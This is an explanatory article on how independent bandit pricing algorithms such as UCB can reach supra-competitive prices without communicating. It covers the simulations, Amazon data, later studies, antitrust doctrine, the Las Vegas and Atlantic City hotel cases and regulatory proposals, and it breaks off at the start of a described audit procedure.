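# Mallesh Pai on algorithmic collusion: what it means for antitrust law and the governance of autonomous algorithms

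## How independent pricing algorithms reach high prices without colluding

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when competing sellers let software set their prices and the software settles on prices higher than competition would produce. The term covers several mechanisms, and in some of them nobody colludes in the ordinary sense. Mallesh Pai, an economist at Rice University, described one such mechanism with Karsten Hansen and Kanishka Misra of the University of California, San Diego. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021), published in *Marketing Science*, shows that pricing programs can end up near the price a cartel would choose even though no program sees a rival's price, no seller communicates with another and nobody built the programs to collude. Antitrust law mostly targets agreements between competitors, and this mechanism doesn't involve an agreement.

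### Competitive prices, cartel prices and tacit collusion

When two sellers offer partial substitutes, such as two brands of headphones, each loses customers when it raises its own price and gains some when the other raises its price. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can increase its profit by changing only its own price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round of pricing). The joint-monopoly price maximises the two sellers' combined profit, so a successful cartel would choose it. Any price above the competitive price is supra-competitive, however it came about.

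Cartel prices are hard to sustain because each seller can usually earn more by undercutting a rival. An explicit cartel deals with this by agreement. Under tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement, in the usual account because each fears that cutting its price would start a price war.

Software can learn this pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let programs compete in a simulated market using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. The situation included both sellers' recent prices. After hundreds of thousands of rounds of training, the programs typically charged somewhat less than the joint-monopoly price and much more than the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then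 gradually raised their prices again. Calvano and colleagues treat this punishment as what makes the outcome collusion. Without it, they argue, high prices may only reflect a failure to find the most profitable strategy.

A program can only punish a price cut that it can observe. Hansen and colleagues took that ability away.

### The model

Two sellers with zero costs set prices at the same moment in each round, choosing among 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00. Each seller's demand is

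demand = 0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

so a ten-cent increase in a seller's own price lowers its sales by 0.09 units, while a ten-cent increase by the rival raises them by 0.06. Neither seller knows this formula. After each round a seller learns only its own profit, blurred by random error. Its software treats profit as depending on its own price alone, and therefore counts the effect of the rival's price as chance. Statisticians call this a misspecified model, meaning a model that omits something that matters.

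Online retailers may leave out competitors' prices because they have enormous numbers of products to price, and a model that includes only the seller's own price is far simpler to run than a model of the whole market. Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of best-selling Amazon products used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account.

Each seller uses a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and has to balance trying options out against using the best one so far. The algorithm in the study is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In its basic version it gives every price an index in round t,

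index = average profit from that price so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The program then charges the price with the highest index. The first term favours prices that have earned well. The second is an allowance for ignorance: it is large for a price with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate. After 100 rounds, a price with 4 trials behind it gets an allowance of about 1.52, and a price with 50 trials about 0.43. A price that the seller has never charged has an infinite index, so the program tries everything once before it repeats anything.

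UCB is a reasonable choice for a seller with no competitors, because it would eventually find the most profitable price whatever the shape of demand. Hansen and colleagues ran their main simulations with a refined version, UCB-tuned, which also adjusts the allowance according to how much profits have varied.

### How 0.80 can look like the best price

At the competitive price of 0.40, each seller sells 0.36 units and earns 0.144 per round. At the joint-monopoly price of 0.80, each sells 0.24 units and earns 0.192. But if its rival charges 0.80, a seller does best by charging about 0.53. It would sell 0.48 units and earn 0.256, a third more than at 0.80. The joint-monopoly price is therefore not an equilibrium, and a seller who knew the demand formula would cut its price.

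Now suppose the seller does not know the formula, and its rival has always charged the same price it did. Setting both prices to p in the formula gives demand of 0.48 − 0.3p. Raising the price seems to lose the seller few sales, because whenever it did so in the past, the rival also raised its price, which sent customers back. The best price on that apparent demand curve is 0.80.

The sellers in the study charge more because they underestimate how strongly customers respond to price, as Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) explain in a policy article, *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms*. The wording in the study's abstract, that sellers "overestimate the own price sensitivity", could be read as the opposite. It makes sense because the slope of demand is a negative number. The sellers' estimate rises from −0.9 to −0.3, which is a higher number but a weaker response to price.

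Ignoring the rival causes no such error when the two prices move independently. If the rival's price averages 0.40, the seller estimates demand as 0.72 − 0.9p. The slope is correct, the constant includes the rival's average effect, and the calculated best price is 0.40. The same misspecified model can lead to the competitive price or the joint-monopoly price, depending on whether past prices were correlated.

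In their online appendix, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) call this reasoning "almost correct". UCB does not fit a demand line. More importantly, the reasoning takes the correlation as given, but the correlation results from the prices the two programs chose. An explanation has to show why programs that never observe each other would run correlated experiments, meaning price trials that move together.

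### Why the programs fall into step

Hansen and colleagues prove that independent algorithms reach high prices in a simple case with two possible prices, high and low, and no random error. Both sellers run the basic UCB index. The proof covers any pair of prices for which a seller gains by undercutting the other but both earn more at the high price than at the low one. At the example's prices of 0.80 and 0.40, each seller earns 0.192 if both charge the high price and 0.144 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.24 and the other sells nothing.

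In the first two rounds, each program must try each price once, in random order. If the orders match, both programs record 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low. If the orders are opposite, both record 0 for the high price and 0.24 for the low. Either way, the two programs have identical records when round three begins.

Because their records are identical, both programs compute the same indices and make the same choice in round three. With no random error, they then earn the same profit, so their records still match and they make the same choice in every later round. They do this by applying the same formula to the same inputs, without sending each other any signal.

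From that point on, neither seller ever charges the low price while the other charges the high one, so neither sees again how profitable undercutting is. A seller that began with the opposite order has one early 0.24 recorded for the low price, but later rounds at 0.144 pull that price's average down, while the average for the high price climbs towards 0.192. Each program is in effect comparing what it earns when both sellers charge the high price with what it earns when both charge the low one.

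The programs never abandon the low price entirely. The allowance for ignorance grows slowly while a price goes unused, and occasionally it lifts the low price's index above the high price's. Both programs then try the low price in the same round, so each earns 0.144 and returns to the high price. The number of low-price rounds grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the total, so their share falls toward zero. With the profits in this example, the formula implies roughly 11,000 low-price rounds in two million, about half of one per cent.

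Random noise can break the pattern. If it affects the two sellers differently, their records diverge and they begin to test prices at different times. Each then learns that the low price earns more whatever the rival does. Hansen and colleagues did not establish in theory how much noise this takes, and used simulations instead.

### Prices at different levels of noise

They simulated 500 markets at each of seven levels of the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how informative one price trial is about true profit relative to the random variation in the result. The random error in profit was at most 0.10 in either direction at a ratio of 10, but at a ratio of 1/10 it could reach 10, far more than any profit available in the market. Every simulation used the full set of 91 prices and ran for two million rounds, and the results come from the last thousand.

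| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price with two sellers | Markets with prices within one cent | Share of attainable profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 1/5 | 0.45 | 4% | 96% |
| 1/2.5 | 0.48 | 7% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

Hansen and colleagues describe prices in the noisiest markets as statistically indistinguishable from the competitive price, and prices in the least noisy markets as statistically indistinguishable from the joint-monopoly price, although the medians do not quite reach either price. As the explanation predicts, prices rise together with the share of markets in which the two sellers charge nearly the same amount. Further evidence about the cause comes from a simulation in which one seller ran UCB and the other simply copied its price. At every level of noise, prices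 came out almost exactly where a single owner of both products would have set them. Programs that kept trying prices at random stayed close to the competitive price.

The last column compares what a seller earned with the most it could have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. In the clearest markets, sellers missed about a fifth of that profit, so each was failing to maximise its own earnings. They still did better than they would have under competition, since two sellers charging 0.75 earn about 0.19 each, compared with 0.144 at the competitive price. This complicates an objection from Calvano and colleagues, who expect firms to drop algorithms that grossly fail to optimise. A seller's own records would hardly reveal the failure, because they contain few rounds in which it undercut its rival, and a firm has little reason to look for faults in software that earns more than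 competition would allow.

The pattern held with a different demand formula and with a different bandit algorithm, the Gittins index, although the median price at the highest ratio was 0.79 in one variation and 0.66 in the other. Changing the noise over time had a larger effect. When the random error grew over the rounds, the median price never rose above 0.53. When the error shrank, prices passed 0.70 at a ratio of 1/2.5, compared with 0.48 under constant noise. Hansen and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the early rounds, when sellers have little data, are decisive.

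### Evidence from Amazon

To see whether real prices look like this, Hansen and colleagues reanalysed data that other researchers had gathered from Amazon in late 2014 and in August and September 2015, recording sellers' prices every 25 minutes. They kept the 830 products for which the two top-listed sellers both changed their prices. The correlations between those two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1, much as in the simulations.

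Under the model, prices should also be higher and more closely correlated where demand is steadier. Hansen and colleagues had no sales figures, so they used variability in the number of new customer reviews as a proxy for variability in demand. For the steadiest quarter of products by this measure, the two top sellers' prices were more correlated and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. The difference in price levels was clearly significant, but the difference in correlations was significant at the usual threshold in only one of two tests (p = 0.02 and 0.09).

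This is consistent with the mechanism but far from proof of it. Hansen and colleagues point out that they could not observe the sellers' algorithms, the sellers' costs or the demand for each product, and that the products were not a random sample. Two sellers who buy from the same wholesaler would also change prices together. Software that tracks competitors' prices looks less likely to explain the correlation, because pairs in which neither seller appeared to use such software had a median correlation of 0.54, against 0.14 for pairs in which both did.

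### Later tests and extensions

In the model, two identical sellers use the same algorithm and set prices at the same time, and demand does not change. Hansen and colleagues list staggered pricing, shifting demand and other algorithms as open questions, and later work has studied several of them.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, extended the theorem from UCB to every deterministic bandit algorithm, provided both sellers use the same one and profits are free of noise. They also simulated sellers that were not identical. When two UCB programs had different settings for how much to explore, 41.3% of 73,000 games still ended with both favouring the high price. When one program started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 did. Sellers evidently don't need to move in exact lockstep to reach high prices, but without it that outcome is no longer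 certain. Pairing different algorithms does more to restore competition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found clearly supra-competitive prices in simulations only when UCB faced UCB, and even then the results varied widely from run to run.

Other researchers have studied sellers who do fit a demand line to their own sales, as in the "almost correct" version of the argument. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) confirms that correlation matters when sellers keep experimenting. If their experiments are independent, the bias disappears and prices reach the competitive level. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) reports that Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) also found conditions that guarantee competitive prices, and that they traced high prices to correlated exploration or to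 sellers updating at different speeds.

Baek and colleagues model sellers who set random, independent prices for a while, then stop experimenting and keep charging whatever price their fitted demand line implies. If the sellers' early prices were similar and on the same side of the competitive price, their later prices begin to move together without prompting and settle above the competitive level, sometimes at the joint-monopoly price. This happens even when demand is noisy, and it doesn't require sellers to make identical choices in every round. Simulations based on the Boston-area rental market showed the same pattern. The result seems to differ from those of the more reassuring studies because the sellers stop experimenting. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) also finds that persistent exploration brings prices back to the competitive level.

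The mechanism may also apply to programs that can see their rivals. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, replicated the Q-learning experiments of Calvano and colleagues, then removed the programs' memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible. Prices still rose above the competitive level. He attributes this to the programs forming their first estimates while their rivals are also experimenting, and then correcting those estimates slowly. On his account, the apparent price wars are a by-product of learning and do not sustain the high prices.

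## Why the agreement requirement misses this conduct, and who could be liable

US price-fixing law rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts read those three terms as a single requirement that competitors must have agreed to limit competition. The Supreme Court has described such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Charging a high price or matching a rival's price is not in itself an offence.

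### Agreement, parallel pricing and intent

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019), Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how firms usually come to restrict competition. Communication lets them adopt a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices high. Harrington uses the word "collusion" only for the scheme. US courts treat both the scheme and the high prices as lawful. They punish the communication, and few have found a conspiracy without some evidence of communication.

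Part of the reason is that innocent firms also price in parallel. When the wholesale price of petrol goes up, every filling station in a town may raise its price by a similar amount at about the same time. To tell this from collusion, a court would have to know why each manager acted. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, gave another reason in 1988 when he said he could see no workable remedy. A court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors will respond.

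Intent matters less than agreement. Judge Richard Posner has written that a firm may lawfully raise its price counting on competitors to follow, as long as it does not communicate with them about it. That firm wants and expects high prices. Good intentions are also no defense for firms that have agreed to fix prices. Judge Carlos Bea explained in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) that once plaintiffs prove such an agreement, courts need not examine what the parties intended or what happened in the market.

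The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. EU courts have defined an agreement much as American ones do, as a "joint intention" or a "concurrence of wills". In a 1972 case about dyestuffs, the European Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without having concluded an agreement. The same court said in the *Suiker Unie* sugar case of 1975 that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do, but may not make direct or indirect contact to influence one another's conduct. Article 101 can therefore cover quite informal exchanges between competitors,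 but it does require an exchange.

### Two sellers with no contact

Suppose two sellers each run UCB, the bandit algorithm in the study by Hansen and colleagues. They have never been in contact, so neither has given or received any assurance about prices. They have no common supplier through which they could reach an understanding. Neither monitors the other's prices, so neither can threaten to punish a price cut. By Harrington's definition, they are not even colluding. Breyer thought a court could not enforce an order to set prices without regard to competitors' reactions, but these sellers already set prices that way, so such an order would change nothing.

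Harrington considers more capable software, which observes rivals' past prices and might learn to punish a price cut. He argues that firms using it would still not violate section 1. If the programs use only ordinary market data, there is no overt act of communication. The managers adopted the software separately and did not foresee that it would lead to collusion, so they had no mutual understanding. Finding out later that a rival also uses such software would not create one.

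That leaves the possibility that the programs themselves agreed. A company can be criminally responsible for antitrust violations by its employees, even when they break company rules. To treat software the same way, a court would have to accept that one program sets a high price on the understanding that the other will too. Harrington doubts that any court would. He draws on the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can follow rules for manipulating symbols without understanding what the symbols mean.

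Harrington quotes an objection from Gosselin and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that a corporation cannot plead ignorance of what its software learned, because programmers can build in compliance with the Sherman Act. He replies that compliance requires only that the programs not communicate, and that programs coordinating through prices alone are doing what human managers may lawfully do. The US Department of Justice took a similar position in 2017, saying that independent adoption of the same or similar pricing algorithms was unlikely to create liability even if it made interdependent pricing more likely. The dispute about machine understanding hardly arises with UCB, because nothing in the program's records represents a competitor.

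In October 2025, Pai told Quanta Magazine, in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, that without "some notion of a threat or an agreement" a regulator would find it very hard to object that prices feel wrong. He was commenting on work by the computer scientists Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two colleagues. In their model, one seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, a learning program that in the long run could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. The other seller draws its prices at random from a fixed set of probabilities weighted towards high prices. It never responds to its rival, so it cannot make threats. Prices still stay high, and neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm. Pai's remark applies equally to the UCB sellers, although they reach high prices in a different way.

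### The hotel cases

Two federal appeals courts have ruled on pricing software, both in cases against casino-hotels that used Cendyn's products. In *Gibson*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had first alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, an agreement among competitors that runs through a common supplier or adviser. On appeal they abandoned that claim and argued only that the hotels' separate software licences, taken together, had raised room prices.

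The court upheld the dismissal. Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm. Hotels that buy the same study of their customers may all end up charging more, but they still have as much reason to compete. Even if each hotel knew that its rivals used the software, its own decision to use it would be parallel conduct and therefore lawful. He wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them, and the case did not require him to decide whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to a third party.

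The American Antitrust Institute warned in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny, although experts agree that such software can raise prices. The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing*, 2025), and on 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear it.

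On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit over hotels in Atlantic City, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make an agreement plausible, so the allegations below are still unproven.

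The plaintiffs alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private price and occupancy data, and that the software used every hotel's data to recommend prices to all of them. They also alleged that each hotel knew its rivals were doing the same. The hotels accepted about 90% of the recommendations. Staff could depart from them only through a special override, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they used it. A Cendyn executive had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

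Parallel prices alone would not have been enough. The Third Circuit looks for "plus factors", further circumstances that point to an agreement, such as a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The plaintiffs said years of poor finances gave the hotels a motive. They also said the hotels acted against their own interest, since a casino-hotel with empty rooms would normally cut its rates to bring in gamblers. Between 2017 and 2019, however, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. The judges reasoned that high rates made sense only if each hotel knew the others would not undercut it, and added, "we can think of no other explanation".

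Hansen and colleagues' mechanism is another explanation, at least in principle. Sellers using UCB algorithms can also charge parallel high prices when each would earn more by undercutting, so a plaintiff could point to parallel conduct and conduct against self-interest even if there was no agreement. The Third Circuit acknowledged that in markets with few sellers, motive and conduct against self-interest may show only interdependence. It also relied on the alleged exchange of private data, which makes its conclusion easier to defend. But where firms set prices with learning algorithms, a failure to undercut is weaker evidence of conspiracy than the judges assumed.

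| | *Gibson* | *Cornish-Adebiyi* | Two independent UCB sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common software supplier | Yes | Yes | No |
| One seller's private data affects prices recommended to another | Plaintiffs did not allege this | Plaintiffs alleged this | No |
| Claim of an agreement among the sellers | Abandoned on appeal | Central to the case | No evidence to support one |
| Outcome | Dismissal upheld | Case continues | No appeals ruling covers it |

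The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that a case can proceed if competitors gave a software company sensitive private information and the company pooled it to recommend prices, but not otherwise. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, make the same distinction, but argue that the cases' similar facts could still interest the Supreme Court. A week after the decision, they thought the Atlantic City defendants would probably file a petition.

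Plaintiffs have good reason to target a common supplier, because its contracts, data feeds and sales material are evidence, and competitors could have reassured one another through it. The Third Circuit quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who asked whether "a guy named Bob" could collect confidential pricing information from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge. If Bob may not do it, she said, an algorithm probably may not either. When two sellers each write their own software, no such intermediary collects their information or tells them what to charge.

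The judges also seemed anxious to leave such sellers alone. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that filed a brief in the case, had asked whether petrol stations would break the law by putting the same pricing formula into their spreadsheets. The court called the caution "well taken" and said that the hotels' alleged conduct went well beyond independently using the same software. UCB is a published formula that any retailer can put into its own code, so two sellers who happen to choose it closely resemble those petrol stations.

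### What a firm would have to answer for

If no agreement exists, the remaining candidate for liability is the firm that deploys the algorithm and profits from it. Hansen and colleagues raise this possibility. They write that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", meaning that sellers can all earn more if they all choose software that ignores competitors. They leave open whether competition policy should be concerned when every firm makes that choice.

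The firms have a joint incentive to keep using misspecified software, but each would still gain on its own by undercutting the other, at least until the rival's program reacted. If they agreed to keep using the software in order to hold prices up, section 1 would apply to that agreement. The law has a gap when each firm makes that choice alone. Ordinary corporate liability does not close the gap, because it holds a company responsible for a violation by somebody acting on its behalf, and here nobody has committed one. Lawmakers would need a new rule, which could depend on what the firm knew, how careful it was, or what prices resulted.

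A rule based on knowledge would cover a firm that adopted or kept software knowing that it would produce supra-competitive prices. A firm that doesn't know what algorithm its rival uses cannot know this. The outcome also depends on how noisy demand is, so a manager may know that the software ignores competitors and still have no reason to expect high prices. The rule would catch a firm whose analysts had simulated the market and recorded the results, which would give other firms a reason not to run simulations. It would miss the managers in one of Harrington's examples, who install learning software they don't understand, see profits rise after a while and decide to keep it.

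Under a negligence rule, a firm would also be liable for what it should have found out. Not knowing the rival's algorithm would be a weaker excuse, since a firm can test its program against several plausible opponents, including a copy of the program, before using it. The firm can also study how noisy demand for its product is. Hansen and colleagues' result depends on this noise, and they point out that data can reveal it.

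It is harder to say what reasonable care would involve. Pricing models that leave out competitors are common among online retailers and in academic research, so a court that judged firms by custom would find nothing unusual. Roth told Quanta Magazine that one way for a seller to miss out on profit is to be "kind of dumb", and that historically this has not been illegal. A badly drafted duty of care could also do harm. If it required firms to track competitors' prices, they would move to software that can detect a price cut and might learn to punish it.

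Liability for outcomes would avoid questions about knowledge and care. A firm would be responsible for supra-competitive prices whether or not it could have foreseen them, and whatever algorithm its rival used. This would be a large change in the United States, where Harrington notes that no law prohibits excessive prices, apart from some states' rules against price gouging. Some other countries do prohibit excessive prices.

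The main objection is that a firm could not tell which price would have been lawful. Even in the simple market that Hansen and colleagues simulated,

competitive price = a / (2b − c)

where a is the demand when both prices are zero, b is the number of sales a seller loses when it raises its price by a dollar, and c is the number it gains when its rival does. With their figures the answer is $0.40. If c were 0.3 instead of 0.6, it would be $0.32. A program that ignores the rival never estimates c, so its owner would have no way to calculate the limit. Real sellers also have costs, many competitors and demand that changes. Harrington makes a related point about prosecuting collusion on the evidence of prices alone: firms that can't predict whether they will be convicted have less reason to change their behaviour, and deterrence is the main purpose of competition law.

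One reply is that the rule could, without naming a price, require firms to vary some of their prices at random and independently of other firms. A seller can do this without knowing anything about its rival. In simulations by Hansen and colleagues, sellers that did so stayed close to the competitive price. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, goes further and would permit only no-swap-regret algorithms. Two such algorithms competing with each other reach competitive prices in equilibrium. He told Quanta Magazine that collusion takes two, so there must always be something a single seller can do to avoid it.

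The result Pai was commenting on limits this reply, because it shows that a seller using a no-swap-regret algorithm can still end up charging high prices if its rival ignores it and sets prices at random. Liability for high prices would then fall on a firm that had used exactly the software Hartline recommends. A duty governing how firms experiment with prices would avoid this problem, so it fits this mechanism better than liability for the prices themselves, though it would leave some high prices unpunished.

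### Section 5 of the FTC Act

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" without requiring an agreement, so the Commission can enforce it against a firm that acted alone. Courts have limited this power. In 1984, in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC*, the Second Circuit set aside an order against makers of petrol additives that had each adopted practices, such as giving advance notice of price increases, that made it easier to keep their prices aligned. The court held that, without an agreement, the Commission needed some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason. A retailer that leaves competitors out of its pricing model because it has millions of products to price has a legitimate business reason. One that did so to keep prices high would be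 more exposed, but the Commission would again have to prove what the retailer knew.

The Commission has used section 5 to challenge a pricing algorithm. Its 2023 complaint against Amazon alleged that a program called Project Nessie identified products for which other online shops would follow a price increase, and then raised Amazon's prices for them. The theory depends on Amazon having predicted and exploited its competitors' responses, so it would be difficult to extend to a seller whose software takes no account of competitors.

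## Restricting what algorithms see and auditing how they behave

Lawmakers could also regulate pricing software directly, by limiting the data it uses, setting rules for its design or checking how it performs. In their 2021 policy article, Hansen and colleagues concluded that keeping competitors' prices out of every seller's algorithm may not lower prices. They also concluded that the markets that most need watching are stable ones, where a seller's sales follow fairly predictably from the prices on offer.

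The second conclusion comes from the simulations, in which prices were higher where demand was less noisy. A regulator can apply it without seeing anyone's software, by measuring how much sales vary. It would also direct attention to more familiar kinds of tacit collusion, because predictable demand helps programs learn about each other as well as about customers. Hansen and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which prices and margins rose after stations with competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change at stations without competitors.

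However, stability depends partly on the seller. One round of the algorithm can last 15 minutes or 100 customers. A seller that keeps each price in place longer averages out more of the random variation, so it learns more from each trial. A regulator would need to know how often firms change their prices as well as how much their sales vary.

### Rules on shared software and competitor data

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, amended the state's antitrust law to cover common pricing algorithms, meaning pricing methods that two or more persons use and that rely on competitor data. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another firm into adopting the prices it recommends. Plaintiffs in California antitrust cases now need only allege facts in their complaints that make an agreement plausible,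 not facts that tend to exclude independent action.

Two UCB sellers may well use the same method, but neither uses competitor data, so the definition does not cover them. The easier pleading rule might help a plaintiff start a case against them, but the plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement.

New York's law applies only to residential rents and bars landlords from setting them with software that gathers data from several property owners, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law would not cover a landlord who ran UCB on the records of its own buildings. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, challenged the law in *RealPage v. James*, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge preliminarily blocked one of its provisions on free-speech grounds. The order suspends enforcement of that provision while the case continues but does not settle whether it is constitutional.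 The free-speech argument is easiest to make for a company that sends price recommendations to others, and would probably be weaker against rules on how a seller tests and records its own prices.

A legislature could drop the reference to competitor data and regulate any pricing method that competitors share. This has some basis in the simulations where high prices appeared mainly when UCB faced UCB. But the law would cover every pair of retailers that took the same formula from a textbook, and a retailer usually can't find out which formula its competitor uses.

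The existing laws address a different danger. Hansen and colleagues describe a model by Harrington in which an outside supplier, knowing that competing firms may use its software, designs it to compete less aggressively than software made for a single firm would. Limits on shared software and pooled data target that supplier, so independent sellers need another remedy.

### Would sellers choose to ignore their competitors?

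A stricter rule could forbid sellers to use competitors' prices at all. This would prevent some harm by stopping price matching. When Hansen and colleagues paired a UCB seller with one that matched its price in real time, the median price was 0.65 in the noisiest markets and 0.80, the joint-monopoly price, in the least noisy. The ban would not affect UCB itself, which does not use competitors' prices.

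Wu and Zeevi give a reason to think such a ban could also do damage. In their model, each seller's demand is a linear function of all sellers' prices, plus random noise that is independent across sellers and rounds. Sellers repeatedly estimate demand from past data, calculate the most profitable price and add a small random change to it as an experiment. "Oblivious" sellers estimate demand from their own prices alone, while "informed" sellers also use competitors' prices and assume that each competitor will next charge its average past price.

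If every seller is oblivious and experiments less over time, prices can settle at many levels. In simulations where two sellers cut back their experiments at the same rate, most markets ended above the competitive price. When one seller kept experimenting more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. The more active seller learned how customers respond to its price, while the other kept making costly mistakes. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than its competitor, until all of them experiment constantly and prices become competitive.

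Constant experiments cost money, because each one moves the price away from its most profitable level. The loss per round is

own-price effect on sales × variance of the random price changes

In the market that Hansen and colleagues simulated, a seller that varied its price evenly by up to five cents either way would lose about 0.00075 per round, or 0.5 per cent of its profit at the competitive price. Informed sellers can avoid this loss by gradually reducing their price experiments. They earn more than oblivious sellers in a mixed market, and when all sellers are informed, prices also reach the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi conclude that sellers will do best if they take competitors' prices into account.

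If they are right, the danger Hansen and colleagues identified should shrink as firms adopt better models. A ban on competitor data would work against this by forcing every seller to stay oblivious to its competitors. Prices might then remain high, or be competitive only while sellers kept paying for experiments.

The argument has weak points. The comparison between the two kinds of seller assumes that oblivious sellers never stop experimenting. If two of them reduce their experimentation together and settle at high prices, both can earn more than informed sellers do. Wu and Zeevi think sellers are unlikely to match their rates of experimentation without explicit coordination, but two retailers that install the same package and keep its default settings would have matching rates. The advantage of being informed may also be small. Half of one per cent of profit might not cover the cost of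 collecting competitors' prices, which the model leaves out. The sellers in the model also fit demand lines, so the results don't carry over directly to UCB.

The model is also of little help in understanding the software that first worried economists. Its informed sellers use competitors' prices only to predict demand, and never punish a price cut. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied received the same kind of data but learned to punish price cuts. A regulator that wants to allow the first use and prevent the second has to look at what the algorithm does with the data.

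### Harrington's ban on certain algorithms

Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties that support supra-competitive prices, whether or not the firms had agreed on anything. He focuses on algorithms because a scheme of rewards and punishments can in principle be inspected when software sets prices, whereas courts cannot see one that exists only in people's heads.

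An investigator could look for a prohibited property by reading the code. This may work for Q-learning, where the program's stored values show which price it would choose in each situation. It rarely works for deep neural networks, so Harrington expects investigators to rely mostly on feeding data into a program and observing its prices. They could hold costs and demand fixed, change the competitors' past prices and see how the program responds. Firms could run the same test to check that they comply.

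Harrington does not want to outlaw every response to competitors' prices, because a firm may need them to estimate demand. He suggests judging a proposed ban by the ratio

chance of prohibiting a collusive algorithm / chance of prohibiting a competitive one

A good ban has a high ratio. To find one, researchers would simulate markets, look for properties that algorithms have when prices are high but not when prices are competitive, and rerun the simulations with those properties banned.

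A ban aimed at reward and punishment would not cover UCB. The program has no input for a competitor's price, so an investigator who changed that price would see no response. Harrington's search method might still find something useful, because it can look for more than punishment. Banning UCB outright would score badly on his ratio, since it prices almost competitively in noisy markets and works well for a seller without competitors. But a regulator could require an independent source of random prices, which UCB also lacks.

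Hansen and colleagues simulated sellers that each charged a random price in 1% of rounds and otherwise charged the price with the highest average profit so far. The median price was 0.42 in the noisiest markets and 0.41 at the other six noise levels. When a seller randomly tries a lower price, its competitor's price usually stays the same, so the seller learns what undercutting earns.

Based on the demand formula, random trials in 1% of rounds would cost a seller about 0.5% of its profit at the competitive price. Competition itself would cost sellers more, because two that had been charging 0.80 would each lose a quarter of their profit. Firms are therefore unlikely to adopt random trials voluntarily. Trials in 1% of rounds also might not be enough for UCB, since the simulated sellers used a different, simpler algorithm between trials.

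### An audit that does not need the code

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that inspectors can learn enough from testing software. Reading code is expensive and may expose trade secrets. A laboratory test can cover only a tiny share of the situations a program will meet, and a firm can design software to behave well under test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. They propose checking the records that an algorithm produces while setting real prices. A seller passes if its prices were close to the most profitable ones available, given its competitors' actual prices.

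The audit has five steps:

1. In each round, the seller records the probability its algorithm gave to every price, the price it then drew and the quantity it sold.
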